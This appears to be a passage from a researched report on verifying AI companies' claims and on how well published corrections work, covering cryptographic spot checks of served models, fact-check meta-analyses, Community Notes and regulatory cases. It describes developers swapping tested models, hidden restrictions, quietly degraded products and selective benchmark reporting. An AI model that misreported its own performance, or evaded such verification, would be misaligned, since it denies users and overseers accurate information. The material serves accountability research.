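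The tested model may also differ from the one customers use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a company could swap versions between the test and the release, and suggest giving every version a unique identifier. A published commitment could serve as the identifier if the company also proved that its answers to customers came from the same weights. Proving every answer would be expensive, but if a proof cost 50 times as much as producing the answer, proving one answer in a thousand would add 5% to the computing bill.

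Such spot checks would catch frequent substitutions quickly. If a company used a different model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The hidden restriction on Fable 5 would have affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, so catching it with the same probability would take about 10,000 checks. For the checks to work, the company must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove. The proof must also cover the full prompt, because a company can weaken an answer by adding instructions without changing the weights.

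Good elicitation may be harder in an enclave. Testers usually get the best from a model by reading its failed attempts, changing the prompt or tools and trying again, but in an enclave both sides have to approve new code. The developer also can't help with a test it isn't allowed to see. Anthropic once said it could have helped METR, then called ARC, to find more worrying behaviour in one of its models if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept this drawback of independence. They suggest giving evaluators more information about the model instead, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

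Mistakes in a secret test are also harder to find, because the developer can't check it for scoring errors. Bucknall and colleagues propose that an independent body accredit evaluators, so that someone examines their methods without publishing the questions.

### Can verification weaken accountability?

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) make a broader objection in *Don't Trust the Process*. They argue that technical methods for verifying claims about AI depend on shared assumptions that nobody has properly examined. In their view, researchers have to simplify a complicated governance problem before a computer can check anything, and they commit systematic fallacies in doing so. Paris and colleagues warn that dishonest companies can exploit the resulting loopholes while the public trusts the process too much. They would keep verification, but want researchers from more disciplines to develop it and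 to combine technical checks with other kinds.

Luck and colleagues worry about cases like the audit they defeated. A customer told that a model had a mathematically proven accuracy of 99% would expect it to be right 99% of the time, and would be badly misled. Google's announcement is less misleading, but a reader could still easily conclude that nobody had to trust Google.

Defenders of verification can reply that it was meant to solve only part of the problem. *Position* (2026), a proposal for common technical standards in AI governance, distinguishes integrity from truthfulness. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered a record, but outsiders must still check whether it was true in the first place. *Position* warns that without such checks, companies' risk records could become "compliance theater", but it also argues that cryptography makes deception harder and makes false claims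 "provable rather than merely disputable".

When developers complained that Anthropic had quietly made Claude Code worse, they had little evidence beyond their own experience. If a company had promised to serve one committed model and couldn't produce a valid proof that a customer's answer came from it, the customer would have a much stronger case. Brundage and colleagues made a similar argument in 2020. They proposed verifiable claims partly because outsiders could not hold companies to vague ethical principles.

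The objection is therefore strongest when verification replaces other scrutiny. If the only alternative is the company's word, a narrow proof is an improvement, as long as the company states exactly what the proof shows. But a regulator who accepted a verified score instead of inspecting the company's records could learn less. For instance, an enclave could have certified the top score among the 27 variants that Meta tried on LMArena without revealing that the other 26 existed.

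## What published corrections change in beliefs, sharing and conduct

Even when a tester shows that a company's claim is wrong, readers may miss the correction or forget it, and the company may keep repeating the claim. Few people have studied the effects of correcting claims about AI, but experiments with fact-checks of politicians and health rumours give a rough idea of what to expect.

### How much people change their minds

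In most of these experiments, researchers show some people a false claim and others the claim plus a correction, then ask everyone how accurate the claim is. To combine results from experiments that used different rating scales, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. They call the result d, and usually describe 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

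*Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 effects from experiments on political claims, with 20,963 participants, and found that fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, with an average effect of d = 0.29. If the answers in both groups follow bell curves, a random person who saw a fact-check would hold a more accurate belief than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fact-checks had no effect.

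Fact-checks changed beliefs less when they used a truth scale, refuted only part of a claim, or addressed a claim from an election campaign. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also limited how far they changed their minds.

Corrections of false claims about science seemed to do worse. In 2023 the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin pooled 205 effects from 74 reports and found an average effect of d = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. Because the interval includes zero, they concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, not successful. They later corrected some of their data, which lowered the average to 0.11, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26, according to *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025).

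Butler and colleagues objected that this average mixes two measurements. Suppose people rate a false claim at 10 out of 100 for accuracy before reading an article that supports it, 50 afterwards, and 30 after reading a correction. The correction has lowered the rating by 20 points but left it 20 points above where it began. Chan and Albarracin counted the first kind of result as positive and the second as negative, and averaged them. In this example the average would be zero, although the correction reversed half of the article's effect.

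Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, separated the effect of the correction, a d of 0.48, from the false belief that remained, a d of −0.39. Chan and Albarracin got 0.39 and −0.34 with a different statistical model. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) explain that they wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, and that only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They say they never meant to suggest that corrections do nothing.

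They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed, so 0.39 may be too high. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages because the studies behind them differ so much from one another. A safer conclusion is that corrections usually weaken false beliefs about science but don't eliminate them.

The two sides also disagree about how many papers misread the 2023 result. Butler and colleagues reviewed 52 papers that cite it and concluded that 18 used it as evidence that corrections don't work. Chan and Albarracin reread the same papers and counted six. Even six suggests that benchmark scores and time horizons may be misread too, since these readers were researchers and the definition was in the article.

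### Which corrections do better

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research identifies factors that make correcting misinformation about science more successful*, Chan recommended writing detailed corrections, making the audience more familiar with the topic, and keeping politics out of discussions of science. If a topic is already polarised, Chan would write the correction to suit the reader's politics.

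This advice comes from the 2023 article and has weaker support than the overall effect. *Does Fact-Checking Really Work?*, a post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters, reports from the same meta-analysis that neither the amount of detail in a correction nor its match with the reader's beliefs seemed to matter. The later changes to the data might explain the difference. The advice also relies on comparisons between studies, so detailed corrections may have done better only because researchers tested them on easier topics.

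Other research supports explaining why a belief is wrong. *The effectiveness of refutation text* pooled 294 effects from 76 studies of scientific misconceptions. Texts that refuted a misconception did consistently better than texts that didn't.

### How long the effect lasts

In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) tested real fact-checks on 10,600 people in countries including Brazil, India, Nigeria and the United States. Participants used a four-point scale to rate false claims, such as the claim that some vaccines permanently alter people's DNA. The corrections improved the accuracy of their ratings by 0.16 points on average, while exposure to the false claims reduced it by 0.09 points.

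Two weeks later, the researchers questioned people in seven of the countries again and found that 39% of the original gain remained. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the lasting effect could be due to chance. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) describes 28 earlier experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which the effects lasted more than two weeks. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, so it has an interest in showing that fact-checking works.

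The corrections had no detectable effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated. Porter and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, because their study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.27 standard deviations or more. Even so, people can accept a correction without changing what they plan to do.

Reminders may reduce forgetting. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that simple "accuracy reminders" made the effects of corrections last significantly longer.

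### Doubt about true claims

A warning about false information can also make people doubt accurate information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw realistic social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation, then rated several true and false claims.

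Nearly all of these approaches lowered belief in the false claims in the United States and Poland, but generally lowered belief in the true ones too. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared.

Fact-checks that confirm a true claim may avoid this problem. Vu and Saling (2026), in *Trust the crowd*, showed 102 people posts about homelessness, followed by a fact-check of each one. Some participants saw fact-checks that appeared to come from Reuters, and others saw notes that appeared to come from ordinary users of X. Average confidence in the claims changed as follows:

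| Claims and source of the fact-check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, Reuters | 55.4% | 49.2% |
| False claims, X users | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| True claims, Reuters | 75.2% | 77.4% |
| True claims, X users | 73.1% | 80.5% |

The two sources did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference. Every participant saw fact-checks, so some of the change may come from answering the same question twice. After reading the corrections, participants still gave the false claims nearly a 50% chance of being true.

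These experiments also ensure that participants see the correction, which people rarely do in ordinary life. Vu and Saling cite research on more than seven million Twitter users in the United States and India, in which mainly the heaviest users engaged with fact-checks. Walter and colleagues, quoted in Chan and Albarracin's reply, conclude that the effects become negligible as experiments come closer to real conditions.

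### What happens to a post after a correction

In X's Community Notes system, users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note appears publicly on the post only if enough users with differing views rate it helpful.

To estimate a note's effect, researchers have to work out how far the post would have spread without it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compares each post that received a note with a mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted so that the mix had spread in the same way until the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) pairs posts with similar authors and content, then compares how reposting changed when a note appeared on one of them.

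| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the dataset | 40,078 | 237,180 |
| Period | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Change in reposts after the note | −46.1% | −61.2% |
| Change in all reposts | −11.6% | −14.9% |

The total falls much less because most reposts come before the note. If a share s of a post's reposts would have come after the note, and the note prevents a share r of those, it prevents s × r of the total. Dividing the last row of the table by the row above gives s, which is about 25% for Slaughter and colleagues and 24% for Chuai and colleagues. By this rough calculation, a typical note appeared after about three quarters of the reposting.

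In Chuai and colleagues' data, posts took an average of 6.25 hours to reach half the reposts they would get in 36 hours. The median note appeared after 18.1 hours. The researchers estimate that total reposts would have been 52.3% lower if every note had appeared within two hours.

Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes reduced a post's total views by 5.5%, compared with 13.3% for likes. Chuai and colleagues found that a note nearly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post, but reduced reposts less when the author had a large following.

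Both studies depend on the comparison posts being similar enough. A post whose proposed note never appeared may have been less clearly misleading, for example. But the two research teams used different methods and reached similar totals. In an experiment with random assignment, *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) also found that fact-checks reduced the sharing of false statements on Facebook by about 45%, whether participants had to see the fact-checks or chose to.

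### Whether politicians become more careful

Corrections that few voters read could still be useful if politicians avoid false statements for fear of being corrected. Nyhan and Reifler tested this in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), which studied 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election.

The researchers sent about a third of the legislators three letters warning that a bad rating from PolitiFact could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. The letters included two examples of Pants on Fire ratings. The researchers sent other legislators letters that mentioned only a study of accuracy in campaigns, to check whether politicians change their behaviour simply because someone is watching. The rest got no letters.

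| Result by election day | Warning letters | Other letters or none |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rating of Half True or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) |

The letters appeared to halve the rate, but the evidence is weak. At the other legislators' rate, the warned group would have had about 11 cases instead of five, so the result depends on roughly six people. The researchers' main test gave p = 0.028, but it was designed to detect only a benefit. A test that also allowed for harm would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

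The study also counted public criticism rather than the false statements themselves. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that the warned legislators spoke less or got less press coverage, but they could not rule out that these legislators had switched to vaguer statements, which would have given PolitiFact less to check.

A later study, Ma, Bergan and colleagues' *Fact-checking as a Deterrent?* (2022), tested the same idea in a different way and found limited evidence for it. However, *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) found in three studies of claims about abortion that fact-checks made people think less of political figures who had spread falsehoods, so politicians do have something to lose. The threat of a fact-check may make some politicians more careful, but nobody has shown that it does so reliably.

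### What AI companies do with bad results

AI companies have sometimes responded to public criticism within a day. The day after Fable 5's release, Anthropic promised to make the model's hidden restriction visible, and OpenAI withdrew three faulty mathematics papers the day after publishing them. But people remember quick reversals more easily than criticism that changed nothing, so these examples are weak evidence of how companies usually respond.

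An older case offers better evidence because researchers repeated the same test after the companies had seen the results. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, for whom no product was wrong more than 0.8% of the time. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again in August 2018 and added two companies. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

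| Company | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies from the first test had released new versions and improved, and the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than any of them. This suggests that the publicity led the three companies to improve, but the study doesn't prove it. Amazon and Kairos weren't in the first test, so they may have improved too. The original three also knew how the test worked and could have prepared for it. But anyone could confirm the improvement on these photographs, because the products were on sale.

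The record for frontier models looks worse. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Among 1,120 findings, the researchers identified 211 that described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company's work. They classed 179 of these as significant risks.

They found no adequate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count, a response had to be specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a new safeguard or an access restriction, and the company had to link it publicly to the finding. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 seems to meet this standard, since Anthropic explained that it blocks the technique Amazon's researchers had used.

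The 86% covers findings that got no adequate response, including any where the company fixed the flaw quietly or didn't credit the evaluator. The share of findings that led to a fix could therefore be well above 14%, but outsiders can't tell which ones did. Companies could easily improve on this by replying publicly to each serious finding, even if only to explain why they disagree.

Governments rarely acted on the findings either. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, only one of them through binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix. Leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model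 safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Belfer Center's results suggest that the agreement will achieve much more if the companies also have to respond to what the auditors find.

Public grading may have somewhat influenced company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published fuller safety frameworks. It also says the frameworks have "weak teeth", since some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. Legal deadlines in the United States and the EU were approaching at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the grades contributed.

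### When a false claim breaks the law

American regulators can force a company to stop making a false claim about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. The SEC brought the Delphia case below, and the FTC brought the other three.

| Company | Claim | Regulator's case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
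| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | Delphia did not have the AI abilities it described | $225,000 penalty |
| DoNotPay, 2024 | Its chatbot was a "robot lawyer" | DoNotPay had not tested whether it was as good as a human lawyer | $193,000 payment and a notice to past subscribers |
| IntelliVision, 2024 | Its face recognition had no racial or gender bias | IntelliVision lacked the evidence | Ban on unsupported claims |
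| Workado, 2025 | Its software detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy on general text was 53% in independent testing | Duty to have evidence for such claims and to notify customers |

The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it, so it did not have to prove that DoNotPay's chatbot was worse than a lawyer. PolitiFact also puts the burden of proof on the speaker, but it can't demand documents or impose a penalty. A regulator can also make the company notify its customers, so the correction reaches many of the people who relied on the claim.

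None of these four companies builds frontier models. Workado's claim was also unusually easy to disprove, because it gave a number and outsiders could test the product. American law generally tolerates "puffery", vague boasts that no reasonable customer would take as fact. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the most intelligent model in the world might well count as puffery, but a false score on a named benchmark probably would not. Like politicians who fear PolitiFact, companies that fear legal trouble therefore have a reason to be vague.

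### What to expect from corrections about AI

A single search of research preprints found no experiment that corrected people's beliefs about what frontier models can do. The closest match, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), told some participants how accurate an AI's recommendations had been. Those participants had more accurate beliefs about the AI than the others did, but used its advice in much the same way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tested the effect of wording rather than of correcting a mistake. It surveyed people's views before and after they read material that described AI in either human-like or neutral language.

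Predictions about how well corrections of AI claims work therefore rely on research about politics and health, and they may be wrong. The most worrying result for AI is that fact-checks work less well when they refute only part of a claim. Many misleading claims about AI contain accurate numbers, as Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4 did. A fact-checker then has to concede the numbers before objecting to how the company used them, and readers may remember the concession better than the objection.

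If Chan is right that familiarity helps, corrections should work better on engineers and corporate buyers than on the general public. An engineer who learns that a score came from four attempts can take that into account, while most people would first need to learn why the number of attempts matters. A correction for the general public would probably work better if it explained one practical consequence, such as how often the model fails on a single attempt.

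Politics may interfere less with corrections of technical AI claims than with corrections about vaccines. Few people have a political reason to care which memory setting OpenAI used on ARC-AGI-3. But claims that America leads China "by a lot", or that AI could threaten humanity, have committed supporters and opponents. For these, who publishes a correction may matter as much as the evidence in it.

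Corrections about AI can also take much longer to appear than notes on X. Epoch AI published its much lower FrontierMath score for o3 about four months after OpenAI's announcement, when most people who saw the announcement had probably stopped thinking about it. Checks that need only published documents can be much faster. So can a warning that nobody outside the company has yet been able to test the model, since it doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true.

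A correction can also stay next to the claim so that later readers see both. ARC Prize has done something similar by publishing GPT-6 Astra's scores from both set-ups together.

People also need correcting when they underestimate AI. An article from March 2026 could accurately report that even the best model had almost completely failed ARC-AGI-3, but anyone who still relied on it in November would have been badly wrong. A fact-checker who judged the article on what its author knew at the time would rate it true. Readers would need an update, or at least a clear date.

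Underestimating a harmful AI ability can be more dangerous than exaggerating it. A customer who believes an inflated coding score may waste money, but a hospital that underestimates AI's hacking ability may leave its network exposed. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for its Astra models could have looked like marketing, but AISI's tests supported it. If people mostly see AI claims debunked, they may start to dismiss accurate warnings, as Hoes and colleagues' results suggest. Evaluators could reduce that risk by publicising the claims they confirm as prominently as the ones they refute.
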